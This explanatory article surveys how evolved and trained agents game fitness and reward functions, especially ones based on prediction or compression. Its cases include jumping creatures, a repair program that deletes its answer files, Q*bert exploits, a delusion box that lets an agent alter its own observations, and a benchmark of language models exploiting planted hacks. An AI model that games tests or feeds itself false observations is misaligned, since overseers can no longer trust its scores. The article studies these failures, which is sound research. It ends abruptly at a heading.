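# How Evolved and Trained Agents Game Compression-Based and Prediction-Based Fitness Functions

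## What are proxy fitness functions and trivial solutions?

A fitness function scores each candidate in an evolutionary search, and the scores determine which candidates reproduce. If researchers want to breed something they can measure, such as a simulated robot that walks a long way, they can use the measurement itself as the fitness function. They have no such measurement for intelligence, curiosity or complexity. Researchers who want agents to evolve or learn these qualities have to score a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. In work going back to 1990, many have chosen how well an agent predicts its inputs, or how much a compressor can shrink some body of data.

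A trivial solution is a candidate that scores well on the proxy but does none of what the designers wanted the proxy to produce. For example, an agent scored on how well it predicts its camera image can point the camera at a blank wall and leave it there.

### Two loops that raise a number

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts from the field, describes evolution in a computer as a simple loop. A program copies a data structure that serves as a genome, randomly alters some elements of the copy, and selects which genomes to copy next. In the paper's example, a designer wants a stable gait for a legged robot. The fitness function measures how far each controller carries the robot before it falls, and the program breeds from the controllers that travelled furthest. The paper compares this to horse breeding.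 The comparison holds only partly, because a breeder looks at the whole animal, while an automated fitness function returns one number.

(Some digital worlds have no explicit fitness function at all. Their organisms compete for memory or processor time, and whatever copies itself persists. The trouble with proxies arises in its plainest form where somebody has written a score.)

Reinforcement learning trains a single agent during its lifetime. At each step the agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that maps situations to actions, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total reward the agent can expect. Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* defines this total as r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where each r is a future reward and the discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) makes later rewards count for less. When γ is 0, only the next reward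 counts.

This set-up rests on the reward hypothesis, which holds that anything we mean by a goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of one scalar signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out which requirements a goal must meet for this to be true. Even when it is true, it implies only that a suitable reward exists, not that the designer has written one.

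The two loops are more alike than their separate literatures suggest. In *Linear combination of one-step predictive information with an external reward*, Zahedi, Martius and Ay (2013) train robot controllers with a reinforcement-learning method that uses variation and selection, as evolution does. The method draws a random vector, then adds it to the policy's parameters to make one candidate and subtracts it to make another. It runs each candidate for a whole episode and shifts the parameters according to which scored higher. In both loops, the designer's goals affect the search only through the evaluator, which is the program, model or person that scores behaviour, and the search keeps whatever raised the score.

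### Prediction as a stand-in for intelligence

Prediction-based rewards are appealing partly because an agent can compute its prediction error from sensor readings it already has, without a teacher or a task. The same formula also works for both a wheeled robot and a program that reads text. Such rewards are called intrinsic because they depend on the agent's own inputs or model, not on success at an outside task.

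Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, argues from principle that a short explanation of the past usually reflects some regularity that will help to predict the future, so any system with future goals gains by compressing the record of what it has sensed. In his example, the short law of gravity lets an observer record many falling apples in few bits, because most of what happens in each fall follows from the law. Adami (2011), in *The Use of Information Theory in Evolutionary Biology*, makes a similar argument from biology, that information is what lets an organism predict its surroundings better than chance, and that the value of this information to the organism is fitness.

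Both arguments give reasons to think that an intelligent or well-adapted system will predict well. Using prediction as a proxy for intelligence requires the converse, that a system which predicts well will be intelligent, and neither argument shows this.

### Surprise in bits

Entropy is the average uncertainty of a signal. The entropy H, in bits, is the sum of −p log₂ p over the signal's possible values, where p is the probability of each value. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a constant signal has 0. Adami calculates the entropy of one position in a gene of the bacterium *E. coli*. Among 33 verified sequences, 17 have the base C at that position, six have T, five have A and five have G. The entropy is 1.765 bits, compared with 2 bits for four equally likely bases. It is lower because the base is partly predictable, and guessing C is right more than half the time.

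Entropy describes a source on average, while code length describes particular data under a particular model. Code length is −log₂ of the probability that the model gives to the data, so an event takes 1 bit to record if the model gave it probability 1/2, 3 bits if it gave it 1/8, and 0 bits if it gave it 1. The code length of a sequence is the sum of −log₂ of each symbol's probability given the symbols before it. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) uses this sum to describe how many bits it takes to compress text with a language model.

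A predictor can produce files of this length through a technique called arithmetic coding. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, illustrate it with the four-letter string AIXI. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible letters in proportion to their predicted probabilities. The letter A, with probability 0.45, narrows the interval to between 0 and 0.45. The letter I then narrows it to between 0.09 and 0.36, and the remaining letters narrow it further. The encoder then writes down a binary number that identifies the final interval, which takes seven digits in this example. Likely letters narrow the interval less, so they add fewer digits. The code for a whole message is within a bit or two of the ideal length, and a decoder running the same model can retrace every step.

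A better predictor is a better compressor, and a compressor can also be used as a predictor. If appending a certain symbol to a text makes the compressed file 2 bits longer, the compressor has in effect given that symbol a probability of 1/4. Shannon's source coding theorem shows that no code can use fewer bits on average than the entropy of the source. A model whose probabilities are wrong uses more bits than this minimum, and the average number it uses, the cross-entropy, is the quantity that developers minimise when they train language models. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) concludes that learning to compress well is equivalent to language modelling, and treats compression as a measure of intelligence.

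Delétang and colleagues tested the equivalence of prediction and compression on images and audio. The language model Chinchilla, trained mainly on text, compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their raw size and recorded speech to 16.4%. The image format PNG reached 58.5%, and the audio format FLAC reached 30.3%. These figures leave out the size of the model. A smaller model, Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, but the compressed file and the parameters together were about fourteen times the size of the original. Code length therefore always depends on which model one assumes and whether the model's size is counted.

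Kolmogorov complexity removes the choice of model. It is the length of the shortest program that prints the data on some fixed universal computer. For data from simple sources, its average is close to the entropy, as *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* explains, but for an individual string, statistical and algorithmic measures can differ enormously. Schmidhuber gives the digits of π as an example. A statistical learner that looks at a limited window of digits finds nothing to exploit, yet a very short program prints all of them. Kolmogorov complexity is awkward as a score because no general method finds the shortest program, so in practice researchers substitute an ordinary compressor. It is also highest for random sequences, as *Organized Complexity* (2016) notes, which most people wouldn't call complex.

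### Three ways to turn bits into a drive

Schmidhuber proposes rewarding compression progress. The agent stores its history, keeps trying to compress it better, and receives intrinsic reward in proportion to the bits it saves each time its compressor improves. On this account, curiosity is a preference for data whose regularities the agent does not yet know but can learn.

Free-energy minimisation began as a theory of the brain, associated mainly with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, start from the premise that a living system must keep its long-run average surprise low, which it can do by improving its predictions or by acting on the world until its inputs match them. *The Price Equation Reveals a Universal Force–Metric–Bias Law* explains that surprise is the negative log probability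 of the data, which is the same as code length when the logarithm is base 2.

Information-driven robotics uses predictive information, the number of bits that a signal's past reveals about its future. The full quantity is usually out of reach on a robot, so Zahedi and colleagues use the one-step version, which compares only neighbouring moments:

I = H(next) − H(next given current)

H(next) is the entropy of the next sensor reading, or the uncertainty about it when the current reading is unknown. H(next given current) is the uncertainty that remains once the current reading is known. A robot increases the difference by making its readings varied, which raises the first term, and by making each reading predictable from the last, which lowers the second. Chen and Prokopenko (2025), in *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality*, note that predictive information is zero both under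 complete order, which has no variety, and under complete randomness, which has no predictability.

Predictive information seems to avoid the blank-wall problem, and the early evidence was encouraging. Martius, Der and Ay (2013), in *Information Driven Self-Organization of Complex Robotic Behaviors*, expected a robot that maximises it to behave in varied ways without becoming chaotic. They cite earlier experiments with a chain of wheeled robots, in which the predictive information of a single wheel counter peaked when the robots cooperated well enough for the whole chain to move around. Zahedi and colleagues mention a simulated snake robot from Prokopenko's group, which had added predictive information to the fitness function. The robot moved more robustly than one evolved for distance alone, but its fitness function still included distance or some other external measure.

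### Four sensor streams

A small example shows what each of these quantities favours when nothing else constrains the search. Suppose an agent has one binary sensor, runs for 1,000 steps, and can choose which of four streams to receive. The first is always 0. The second alternates between 0 and 1. The third switches value with probability 0.1 at each step. The fourth is a sequence of fair coin flips.

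In the third stream, a switch has probability 0.1 and takes 3.32 bits to record, while a repeat has probability 0.9 and takes 0.15 bits. The average is 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15, or about 0.47 bits a step. Over the long run the stream spends half its time at each value, so H(next) is 1 bit and the one-step predictive information is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

| Stream | H(next), bits | H(next given current), bits | Code length if the coder ignores the past, bits | Code length if the coder sees the previous step, bits | One-step predictive information, bits |
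|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strict alternation | 1 | 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Switches with probability 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 1,000 | about 470 | 0.53 |
| Fair coin flips | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The code lengths are for a coder that already has the right probabilities, so they don't include the bits needed to describe those probabilities. The single bit for the alternating stream records whether it began with 0 or 1.

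An agent that minimises code length should choose the constant stream. If the coder uses the previous step, strict alternation takes at most one bit more in total, and both streams average zero bits per step over a long stream. If the coder ignores the past, alternation takes as many bits as coin flips. Crutchfield and Feldman make the general point in the title of *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*: a regularity that an observer fails to detect appears as randomness in the measurements.

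An agent that maximises code length should choose the coin flips, and so should one that maximises Kolmogorov complexity, because almost any program that prints 1,000 coin flips has to contain them.

An agent with a binary sensor that maximises one-step predictive information should choose strict alternation. The score cannot exceed H(next), which is at most 1 bit for a binary sensor. To reach 1 bit, the stream must visit both values equally often and the current value must determine the next. Only a stream that flips at every step does both. Alternation is the extreme case of a tendency that *Learning and exploration in action-perception loops* describes, in which the objective favours behaviour that makes sensory inputs change often while staying predictable.

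A richer sensor or a longer memory does not remove the problem. With more sensor values, an agent can still reach the maximum score by stepping through all of them in a fixed order. If the score covers the whole past and the whole future, Crutchfield and Feldman show that any pattern repeating every p steps has log₂ p bits of predictive information. A 16-step loop therefore scores 4 bits, more than seven times the score of the stream with the occasional switch. Of the four streams, only the one with the occasional switch mixes regularity with chance, as real sensor data tend to, but it does not score highest on any of the objectives.

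Real robots may not reach these optima. A heavy body with noisy sensors cannot easily flip its readings at every step, which may be part of why the robot experiments produced livelier behaviour than expected from the arithmetic. If so, the interesting behaviour depends on the body, and a different body or simulator could make the degenerate optimum reachable again.

Schmidhuber's *Driven by Compression Progress* addresses both ends of the table. An agent that stays in the dark and an agent that watches white noise are equally bored, because neither can improve its compression any further. To avoid both outcomes, the paper rewards the agent for the bits it saves by improving its compression, instead of for the total number of bits. This reward eventually falls to zero on all four streams. On the third, for example, the agent can save no more bits once it has learned that the stream switches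 one time in ten.

In ordinary training, developers fix the text a language model learns from, so the model can shorten the code only by predicting that text better. Low code length is therefore fairly good evidence that the model has learned something about the text. An agent whose actions influence its data can also improve its score by arranging for data that is easier to predict.

### Pass-through, collapse and memorisation

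Trivial solutions come in three main kinds, and not all of them need control over the input.

Pass-through is a trivial solution that copies its input, or another ready-made signal, to its output. On the third stream above, a network that outputs the current value as its prediction of the next is right nine times in ten, and no predictor can be right more often.

Collapse is a trivial solution in which behaviour, outputs or internal representations shrink to one or a few constant values. Lehman and colleagues describe a program-repair system that was meant to fix a sorting program. It evolved a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because the tests checked only whether the output was in order.

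An agent memorises when it stores the particular test cases, or a regularity in how they are presented, instead of learning the general skill. In another case, simulated foragers had to learn which objects were poisonous, but food and poison always alternated, and the winning networks simply reversed their response after each reward or punishment.

Reward hacking is a broader term for raising the score in any way that defeats its purpose. It includes trivial solutions, which achieve none of that purpose, and partial cases, such as an agent that does the task but also inflates its score.

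Whether a solution is trivial depends on the purpose of the experiment, and the score alone cannot settle it. In one task, Zahedi and colleagues had controllers swing up a pole hinged to a cart and balance it in the middle of a track. A successful controller holds the pole's angle nearly still, which lowers the entropy of the angle readings. They chose the task partly because success conflicts with maximising predictive information. Nearly constant readings show that the pole is balanced in this task, but would count as collapse in an experiment on curiosity.

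## Which cases are on record, and how reliable is the record?

Researchers in digital evolution had long swapped stories about fitness functions that went wrong, mostly in conversation and at conferences. To collect these stories, Lehman and colleagues sent a call for anecdotes to the field's mailing lists. They received 90 submissions and chose 32, which represent the work of more than 50 researchers. The contributors of those 32 became co-authors. The collection appeared as a preprint in 2018 and in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2020.

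"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" sorts its 32 anecdotes into four categories. "Misspecified fitness functions" covers scores that failed to capture what the experimenter wanted. "Unintended debugging" covers candidates that exploited a fault in a simulator or in hardware. The other two cover legitimate solutions that went beyond what the experimenters expected, and outcomes that resemble those of biology, such as digital parasites. Gaming falls mainly in the first two categories, so not all 32 anecdotes are examples of it.

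The other main record is *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public spreadsheet that Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind compiled from earlier lists and readers' contributions. Specification gaming means nearly the same as reward hacking. The spreadsheet covers reinforcement learning as well as evolution. It began in April 2018 with 30 examples and had around 60 by 2020 (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, *Specification gaming*, 2020). A copy whose newest entry dates from 2021 has 62. Anyone can submit a case, so the current total may be higher.

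The two records are not independent, because 14 of the 62 entries credit Lehman and colleagues and three more describe cases that also appear in their collection. The remaining entries vary widely in how easy they are to check. Many cite research papers, but one rests on a tweet about a robot vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers on the back, and another on a forum comment about an image classifier that inferred labels from where the files were stored on a hard drive.

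### Krčah's jumping creatures

In *Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots*, Krčah (2008) evolved the bodies and controllers of simulated robots for walking, jumping, swimming and following a light. Lehman and colleagues describe how Krčah repaired the score for jumping and the robots then evolved to game the repaired version.

The first score was the greatest height a creature's centre of gravity reached during the test. Evolution produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground, which was roughly what Krčah wanted. It also occasionally produced a tall tower that stood still.

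Towers did well because the score added the height of the body to the height of the jump, and a taller body needs no muscles or timing. If a jumper's centre of gravity is halfway up its body, it starts at 7.5 cm and reaches 14.5 cm at the top of the jump. A uniform tower 30 cm tall has its centre of gravity at 15 cm, so it scores higher without moving.

Krčah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that started lowest. A motionless tower gains nothing under this score, because its bottom block stays on the ground. In the new experiments, some creatures were extremely tall and scored nearly ten times better than before. Judged by score alone, this looked like a large improvement in jumping.

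Krčah watched the creatures and saw that they were falling head first instead of jumping. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. At the start of the test, the creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and somersaulted as it fell, swinging the foot up into the air. The evaluator measured the height of the block that had started lowest, which was the foot, so it recorded a very high jump.

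The repair ruled out standing towers, but a creature could still raise its score by growing taller. When a pole turns over, its foot can rise nearly as far as the pole is long, so a longer pole scores higher. A stricter score would measure the height of whichever part is lowest at each moment, then take the largest of those values. A somersaulting pole would gain little under this score, because its head is near the ground while its foot is in the air.

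Even the stricter score would depend on an accurate simulator. Karl Sims, whose 1994 virtual creatures were the model for Krčah's, had earlier bred creatures for jumping. Some knocked the corners of two body parts together, which triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air. Their lowest part did leave the ground in the simulation. Lehman and colleagues report no third score for Krčah's jumpers, so it is unclear whether any later version worked.

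*Genetic Robots*, a programmer's first-person account, describes a similar sequence. The first fitness function measured how well a robot crossed a room, and the program evolved a tall stick that fell over. The programmer wanted the robot to go back and forth, so the next function measured how quickly it could touch one wall and then the other. The program evolved a very wide robot that collapsed, touching the right wall and then the left. The programmer then removed the walls and scored the distance covered in a fixed time.

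### Other cases in which the score measured behaviour or output

None of the scores in the table below involves prediction or compression. Each measures something the designers could observe directly, such as speed, height or a program's output. Scores like these are easier to write well than scores meant to evolve curiosity or intelligence.

| Case | Intended result | Measured score | What evolved | What fixed it |
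|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's land creatures | Walking or crawling | Average ground speed over ten simulated seconds | Tall, rigid bodies that fell over, some adding a somersault | Letting each body settle before scoring began |
| Krčah's jumpers, first score | Jumping high | Greatest height of the centre of gravity | Tall towers that stood still | A new score, which evolution also gamed |
| Krčah's jumpers, second score | Jumping high | Greatest height of the block that started lowest | Top-heavy poles that turned over | No fix reported |
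| GenProg, sorting program | A working sorting program | Tests of whether the output was in order | A program that always returned an empty list | Changing the score or banning certain behaviour |
| Program repair with stored answers | Output that matches the answers | Difference between the output and the target files | A program that deleted the target files | Changing the score or banning certain behaviour |
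| Carbon structures | A new low-energy molecule | Energy according to a physics model | All the atoms on one point | A patch to the model, after which evolution broke another physical law |
| Aircraft braking | A fast, gentle stop | Mechanical stress in a simulator | Forces so large that they overflowed and registered as zero | No fix reported |
| Q*bert | Playing an Atari game well | Points | Moves that triggered a bug and earned nearly a million points | No fix reported |

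GenProg, the program-repair system behind the empty list described earlier, evolves patches for faulty software and scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. In the deleted-files case, many candidates suddenly received perfect scores after several generations, although their programs were clearly still broken. One candidate had deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the test function gave a perfect score whenever those files were missing. Every other candidate then scored perfectly too, without having changed. In another project, the designers limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because sleeping uses no processor time.

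Lehman and colleagues write that changing the score or banning certain behaviour eventually led to properly improved programs in all these cases. A later audit by Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness of Generate-And-Validate Patch Generation System*, is less reassuring about program repair in general. It re-examined patches reported for GenProg and two similar systems. Because of errors in the evaluation software, most of the patches did not give correct outputs even on the tests meant to screen them. The overwhelming majority were incorrect and amounted to deleting some of the program's functionality.

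GenProg's creators still value it, chiefly as an existence proof that software could generate useful patches for non-trivial bugs (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025, *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*). The audit is compatible with that view, since a few useful patches are enough for an existence proof.

In the carbon case, William Punch, a specialist in evolutionary computation, worked with a group of physicists to find something like a buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon atoms. They had a well-vetted model of the forces between the atoms. The search put all the atoms in the same place. The physicists patched the model to forbid this, and the next run found another impossible arrangement with very low energy. The physicists then ended the collaboration. The earlier vetting had presumably covered only arrangements that physicists would think to try, but the search could try others.

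The Q*bert result is the best documented of these cases, because the experimenters published their scores. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used a simple evolutionary method to train neural networks on eight Atari games. In Q*bert, the player hops between platforms. One network completed the first level, but the game did not advance to the second. Instead, the platforms blinked and the points kept accumulating while the agent jumped about, seemingly at random. Lehman and colleagues report that the record score rose from about 24,000 to nearly a million, and that the game's original developers had not known about the bug.

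The typical score was much lower than "nearly a million". Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained three networks in this setting and tested each in 30 episodes. Only the best network reached nearly a million points, in about a quarter of its episodes. It scored low in the other 22 and averaged 263,242 points, with a standard deviation of 433,050. The other two networks averaged 16,673 and 5,137.

### Gaming and valid surprises

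Lehman and colleagues distinguish gamed scores from valid solutions that nobody expected. In one valid case, researchers evolved gaits for a six-legged robot so that it could keep moving if it damaged a leg. They searched for the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground, and assumed that no gait could exist in which no foot ever touched it. Evolution found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

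The behaviour alone resembles that of Sims's falling creatures, because in both cases an odd movement meets the stated condition in a way the designer had not imagined. But the researchers wanted ways to move without working legs, and elbow-walking is one. Sims wanted locomotion, which falling over does not provide because the creature cannot go any further.

Exhaustive testing can sometimes show whether a suspicious solution is valid. Babak Hodjat's team evolved rules for a multiplexer, a device that selects one of several input signals and forwards it. The winning solution seemed to have too few rules to work, so the team suspected that it had exploited an error in the fitness calculation. They tested it on every possible input, and it was right every time. It managed with so few rules by using the order in which the software evaluated them. The team could test it exhaustively because a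 multiplexer has a finite set of inputs and one correct answer for each, which is not true of curiosity or complexity.

Sources disagree about whether some other cases count as gaming. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one, and after 5,000 generations it did so perfectly. However, it worked only at the laboratory's temperatures and relied on manufacturing quirks of that particular chip. When Thompson disabled parts that had no connection to the main circuit, it performed worse. Lehman and colleagues count the circuit among the valid solutions, while *Specification Gaming Examples* lists it as gaming. Both positions are defensible, because the circuit does distinguish the signals but would be useless to an engineer who wanted a design to manufacture.

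Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum and write that there is no objective way to tell the desirable ones from the undesirable. They add that intent can vary with the purpose of the research. If Atari games serve only to test how well an algorithm raises a score, exploiting a loophole is legitimate, and by that standard the Q*bert network did very well. It fails only if the aim was an agent that plays the game as people understand it.

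### The missing base rates

The collection is good evidence that gaming happens, because the accounts come from the people who ran the experiments. It is weak evidence of how often gaming happens, because the organisers chose the anecdotes for interest, calling them a "greatest hits" collection, and nobody counted the runs in which nothing went wrong. Lehman and colleagues conclude from the number and variety of their stories that surprise is common in digital evolution. They may well be right, and experienced researchers in the field seem to agree, but the 90 submissions could come from a few hundred experiments or from many thousands, which would imply very different frequencies.

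Some biases instead cause gaming to be underreported. Lehman and colleagues explain that researchers conventionally report their final successful experiments as if they had run no others, and that reviewers often punish departures from this convention. Gaming that an experimenter fixed before publication therefore tends to go unreported. Gaming that nobody noticed is also missing from the record, and the program-repair patches might have been missing too without the audit.

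A careful count of runs can still leave out gaming, as Krčah's conference slides show. Krčah ran each configuration 30 times and counted a run as successful if any robot reached a preset score within 30,000 evaluations. In one comparison, the full algorithm failed in 8% of runs. Krčah does not mention towers or pole-vaulters in the slides, and a run would count as successful even if the robot that reached the score was a pole-vaulter.

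First-hand accounts can also conflict. In a second Q*bert exploit, the agent repeatedly lured an enemy into following it off the edge. Chrabaszcz and colleagues report that the agent lost a life each time but earned enough points from the kill to win one back. Lehman and colleagues report that a bug kept the game from counting the death as a lost life. Chrabaszcz and Hutter co-authored both papers. The discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion that the agent found a loop, but it is a reason for caution about the finer details of cases that have no published paper.

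The spreadsheet often cannot independently confirm cases in the Lehman collection. For example, its source for both GenProg cases is a keynote talk, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013), and Weimer helped create GenProg and co-authored the Lehman collection. The same overlap affects the entries on evolved agents that memorised the order of a test or recognised its inputs.

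The survey of researchers that Lehman and colleagues suggest as future work would reach people with nothing strange to report, but it would still rely on their memories. To measure a proper rate, experimenters need to know in advance what gaming would look like and check every run for it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes a benchmark that meets this requirement for language models, using 21 text-based game environments with planted exploits. Each model gets five attempts of three games each in every environment, and the hack rate is the share of attempts in which the model used the exploit. The rates differed widely between environments, even when the exploits were of the same type. Rates may also differ widely between evolutionary searches, in which case a rate measured on jumping creatures would be a poor guide to how often evolution games some other score.

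## What happens when agents are rewarded for predictable inputs?

An agent rewarded for predictable inputs can learn to predict the inputs it already gets, or it can act to get easier ones. Theory suggests that a capable agent will choose easier inputs whenever it can get them, and most experiments support this. In the cases that turned out well, something other than the reward prevented the agent from getting easy inputs.

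### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) study variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its history, gives simpler environments a higher prior probability, and picks the action with the highest expected future utility. The prediction-seeking variant receives a utility of 1 when it predicts its next input correctly and 0 otherwise.

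Ring and Orseau then add a delusion box, which sits between the environment and the agent's senses. At every step the agent can send the box a program that turns the environment's real output into anything the agent likes. Until the agent sends one, the box leaves the output unchanged.

"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" argues that a prediction-seeking agent with a delusion box, a device that lets it alter its own observations, will use the box to feed itself a predictable sequence. An ideal predictor makes roughly −log₂ P errors before it settles on a hypothesis with prior probability P, because each error rules out at least half of what it still thought possible. Suppose the environments that contain a delusion box have a combined prior probability of 1/16, and the true environment, which is one of them, has a prior of about one in a million. The agent needs about 4 errors to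 conclude that it has a box, but about 20 to learn how the true environment works. After the fourth error, it can program the box to output only zeros and make no more errors. If it kept watching the real environment, it would risk about 16 more.

A reward-seeking agent uses the box too, but it only has to overwrite its reward signal and can still observe everything else. The prediction-seeking agent has to replace its observations, so it can no longer observe its environment. Ring and Orseau compare four kinds of agent, and only the knowledge-seeking one avoids using the box constantly.

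These are arguments, not experiments, about idealised agents that nobody can build because no computer could carry out their calculations. Ring and Orseau offer "statements" and "arguments" in place of theorems and proofs, and they assume that the agent has already explored enough to suspect that the box exists. The agents are also immortal at this stage, so they lose nothing when they stop observing the world. When Ring and Orseau let the environment alter the agent's code, the prediction-seeking agent comes to resemble one that tries to survive, which gives it some reason to keep observing the world.

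Real agents don't need a special device, however. Ring and Orseau present the box as an abstraction of the control that any real agent has over its immediate surroundings. A robot with a camera, for example, can make its input predictable by facing a blank wall.

### The dark-room problem

Animals seem to be a counterexample because they play and explore even though, according to the free-energy theory of the brain, they act to keep their surprise low. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this puzzle as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). Thornton objects that if an agent bases its probabilities only on how often it has met each input, the surest way to reduce surprise is to find the nearest dark room and never move again.

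Friston replies that surprise is always relative to a model. A dark room does minimize the entropy of the sensory signal, but the theory concerns average surprise under the agent's own expectations. Suppose an animal's model gives darkness a probability of 1/64 at any moment and divides the rest equally among seven ordinary scenes. Each dark moment then carries 6 bits of surprise and each ordinary scene about 2.8 bits, so the animal lowers its average surprise by leaving.

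This arithmetic works only while the model stays fixed. If the animal updates its model from what it senses, each moment in the dark makes it expect darkness more, and its surprise falls towards zero. The reply therefore requires some expectations that experience cannot overwrite. Schwartenbeck and colleagues suggest that natural selection can provide these as innate beliefs, such as an aversion to low blood sugar or dehydration. An animal that stays in a dark room gets hungry, and its hunger remains surprising even after it gets used to the dark.

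This answer is reasonable as biology, because animals that expected to sit in the dark, and starved there, left few descendants. Friston accepts that the reasoning is circular and compares it to natural selection, where organisms exist because they are fit and count as fit because they exist. Some animals do live in caves, and on this account they expect to be in one.

The answer is much less useful to someone building an agent, because a fixed expectation that the agent acts to fulfil functions as a goal. Researchers in active inference, the branch of free-energy theory that deals with action, use expectations this way. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) describes it as standard practice in the field to avoid reward functions and use prior beliefs about desired observations instead. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* explains that an agent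 without preferences minimises free energy by fitting its model to the world. An agent with preferences must also bring about the observations it prefers, so its preferences are what make it leave the dark room.

So the reply does move the goal into the agent's expectations. Anyone who wants a curious robot would have to write down expectations that make idleness improbable, which looks about as hard as writing a fitness function for curiosity.

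Thornton makes a similar point with four imaginary camera robots built to film football matches. All four minimise surprise, but they assign probabilities differently. Each sees a patch of pink in the corner of its image.

- The first robot bases its probabilities on how light falls on solid objects. It finds pink slightly unlikely, moves about to sharpen the edge of the patch and crashes into a barrier.
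- The second uses the overall statistics of the image, finds blobs perfectly normal and does nothing.
- The third expects texture everywhere, so it wanders off and ends up looking at a tartan flag in a back room.
- The fourth understands football and the world roughly as people do. It recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

None of them does anything to film the match better. Friston answers that only one model has the lowest average free energy in a given environment, and that evolution or a designer would select that one. Clark objects that someone still has to specify the job and the period over which to average. This objection seems right when a designer does the selecting. If the designer selects for low average surprise, the second robot, which is hardly ever surprised and never moves, looks like a strong candidate, so a designer who wants good footage has to select for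 the quality of the footage.

Another reply relies on exploration instead of fixed preferences. Sun and Firestone revived the objection in 2020, and *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) summarises a response that the exploratory drives in expected free energy are enough to move an agent out of a dark room. Active-inference agents minimise expected free energy when they choose between courses of action, and it is lower when they expect to gain information. Supporters see no conflict with surprise minimisation. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) describes the theory as one in which exploration raises surprise for a while in order to lower it later. This may well work, but an engineer who builds such an agent is rewarding information gain as well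 as predictability.

### Surprise minimisation where the world won't keep still

In *SMiRL* (surprise-minimising reinforcement learning), Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) tried the objective without innate expectations. During each episode, the program fits a simple probability model to the states the agent has visited so far. The reward at each step is the log probability of the current state under that model, which is the negative of the state's code length. The agent also sees the model's current parameters, so it can learn to plan for how the states it visits now will affect later surprise.

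An agent rewarded for predictable inputs should stand still in a quiet room. Berseth and colleagues note that their method, SMiRL, may trivially find low-entropy policies in static environments. They built it for unstable environments, where disruptions happen whether or not the agent acts. In Tetris, for example, new pieces keep falling, and an idle player's board soon fills up. The board stays in familiar states only if the player keeps clearing rows.

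After 3,000 rounds of training, an agent rewarded for predictable inputs played Tetris almost perfectly, without dying, and matched an agent trained directly to avoid death. In two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, agents learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while objects flew at it.

Berseth and colleagues also propose measuring instability by comparing the entropy of the states visited under SMiRL, a random policy and a novelty-seeking method called RND. In Tetris, SMiRL's entropy was 11.9 lower than the random policy's, while RND's was only 1.5 higher. Random play was already close to maximum disorder, and an agent needed skill to keep the game orderly. In the Atari game Berzerk, SMiRL's entropy was only 2.9 lower than the random policy's and RND's was 17.2 higher, which suggests that keeping the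 game orderly took little skill. Most of the Atari games they checked didn't show the pattern found in Tetris, and they expected SMiRL to do poorly on most Atari games.

Furutanpey and Dustdar ran the method in a static environment, a small maze with one exit. Over 15 training runs, the best average rate of reaching the exit was 0.01 for SMiRL agents and 1.00 for RND agents. In a second world, where the agent chases randomly moving butterflies, SMiRL averaged 2.71 catches per episode, compared with 2.29 for a random walker and 3.26 for RND. Furutanpey and Dustdar had described this world as suited to surprise minimisation, so surprise minimisation is not always the best available objective, even in an unstable environment.

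SMiRL can also fail in the unstable environments that suit it. In a haunted-house game, the agent could escape its pursuers by finding a safe room behind doors that moved between episodes. Searching for the room raised the agent's surprise at first but greatly lowered it afterwards. SMiRL alone did not explore enough to find the room, and succeeded only after Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for visiting new states.

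In Tetris, low surprise happens to coincide with good play, so an agent rewarded for low surprise also learns to play well. An experimenter who picks such an environment has partly specified the goal. Another experiment by Berseth and colleagues specified it explicitly. They loaded the probability model with pictures of a desired Tetris board before the game began, and the agent arranged its blocks towards the pattern in the pictures, a box in one case and a checkerboard in another. Those preset expectations served as a goal, as the fixed expectations in the dark-room reply do.

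### A dark room for language models

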